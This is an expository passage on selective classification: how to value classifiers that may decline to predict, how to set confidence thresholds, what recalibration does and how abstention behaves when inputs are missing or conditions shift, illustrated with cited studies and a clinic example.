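Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, use declining every case as the zero point. A correct decision is worth 1 and an error costs $k$, so a model with coverage $q$ and accuracy $a$ on the cases it decides has the value

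$$V=q\,\bigl(a-k(1-a)\bigr)$$

Using a model with negative value is worse than switching it off. If an error is $k$ times as bad as a correct decision is good, a model with calibrated scores should decide a case only when its confidence is above $k/(k+1)$, which is 0.8 for $k = 4$. If one kind of error is worse than the other, each predicted class needs its own threshold.

They applied this to models that classify hate speech, clickbait and product reviews, using the formula for the threshold. One hate-speech model was right 73% of the time but had a value of −0.21 at $k=4$ and −1.5 at $k=10$. Temperature scaling, which recalibrates a model by dividing its raw outputs by one constant, raised both values to exactly zero, because the recalibrated model declined to predict in every case. On reviews of kitchen products with $k=8$, logistic regression with 78% accuracy had a higher value than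 an elaborate neural network with 82%. Recalibration raised the value of logistic regression from 0.06 to 0.15 and that of the neural network from −0.19 to 0.10.

Sayin and colleagues also argue that the ordinary cost of errors is a poor way to judge a model that may decline to predict. On reviews of electronics, with false negatives costing ten times as much as false positives, the model with the lowest error cost had a value of −0.25, while logistic regression had 0.28. But the error costs in their table rise linearly with the cost of a false negative, which means the models' decisions never changed. Some of the disagreement between error cost and value therefore comes from keeping the threshold fixed, and a fairer comparison would have adjusted it.

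Recalibration mainly corrects how many cases a model declines and does much less to improve which cases it declines. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling improved calibration considerably but did not make models better at declining the cases they would get wrong. As the test data moved further from the training data, the models became worse at picking out the easy cases.

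Missing inputs are a particular danger because a model may not become less confident when it has less evidence. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gave Google's Gemini a third as many frames of each video and found that its confidence changed only modestly. Similarly, the clinic's filled-in model gives people who are negative on test 1 a 99.2% chance of being healthy, although they haven't had the test that would justify such confidence. A clinic that plans to decline uncertain cases should therefore first recalibrate the model for each combination of missing inputs, or refer anyone who lacks an essential test.

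### Declining after conditions change

Declining to predict in some cases can keep a model usable when conditions change, but the drawbacks depend on what changed. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that accept only cases above a confidence threshold and must be right on at least 90% of them. To test a threshold, they use a labelled sample to calculate the highest error rate consistent with the errors among the accepted cases. The threshold fails if that rate is above 10%, and if no threshold passes, the model has to decline every case.

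The number of labels needed depends mostly on how far the true error rate is below the limit. If the true rate is 5%, an 80% chance of passing requires 179 accepted cases for a single group. Guaranteeing fifty groups separately requires 450 cases in each group. If the true rate is 9%, just below the limit, that rises to 13,407 cases in each group.

Priye and colleagues tested changed conditions using requests to a virtual assistant, some of which it could not handle. When these rose to 30% of the traffic, the old rule's accuracy on accepted cases fell to 75.3%. This is a change in class proportions, so reweighting the old labelled cases can correct for it. With the exact proportions, accuracy on accepted cases returned to 93.5%, but the model decided only 45.5% of requests. When they had to estimate the weights, the model decided 68.7% of requests and got 86.7% of those right, which missed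 the target.

They then changed the relation between features and label by turning some of the model's confident correct answers into errors without altering the requests. Reweighting did not help because the features had not changed. When they changed 5% of these answers, new labels restored accuracy to 91.3% at 51.7% coverage. At 10%, no confidence limit passed even with new labels, and the model declined every request. Declining is right in this case because errors spread among the most confident answers leave no safe group to accept.

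Such a change was also hard to notice in time. A monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic caught a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 checks, and by then the model had classified many of the affected cases. The clinic's variant would be much easier to detect because it more than doubles the illness rate among people who are negative on test 1. But the clinic would see the change only if it kept diagnosing a random sample of the people it sends home based on the model, and it would have to budget for those diagnoses as well as the tests.
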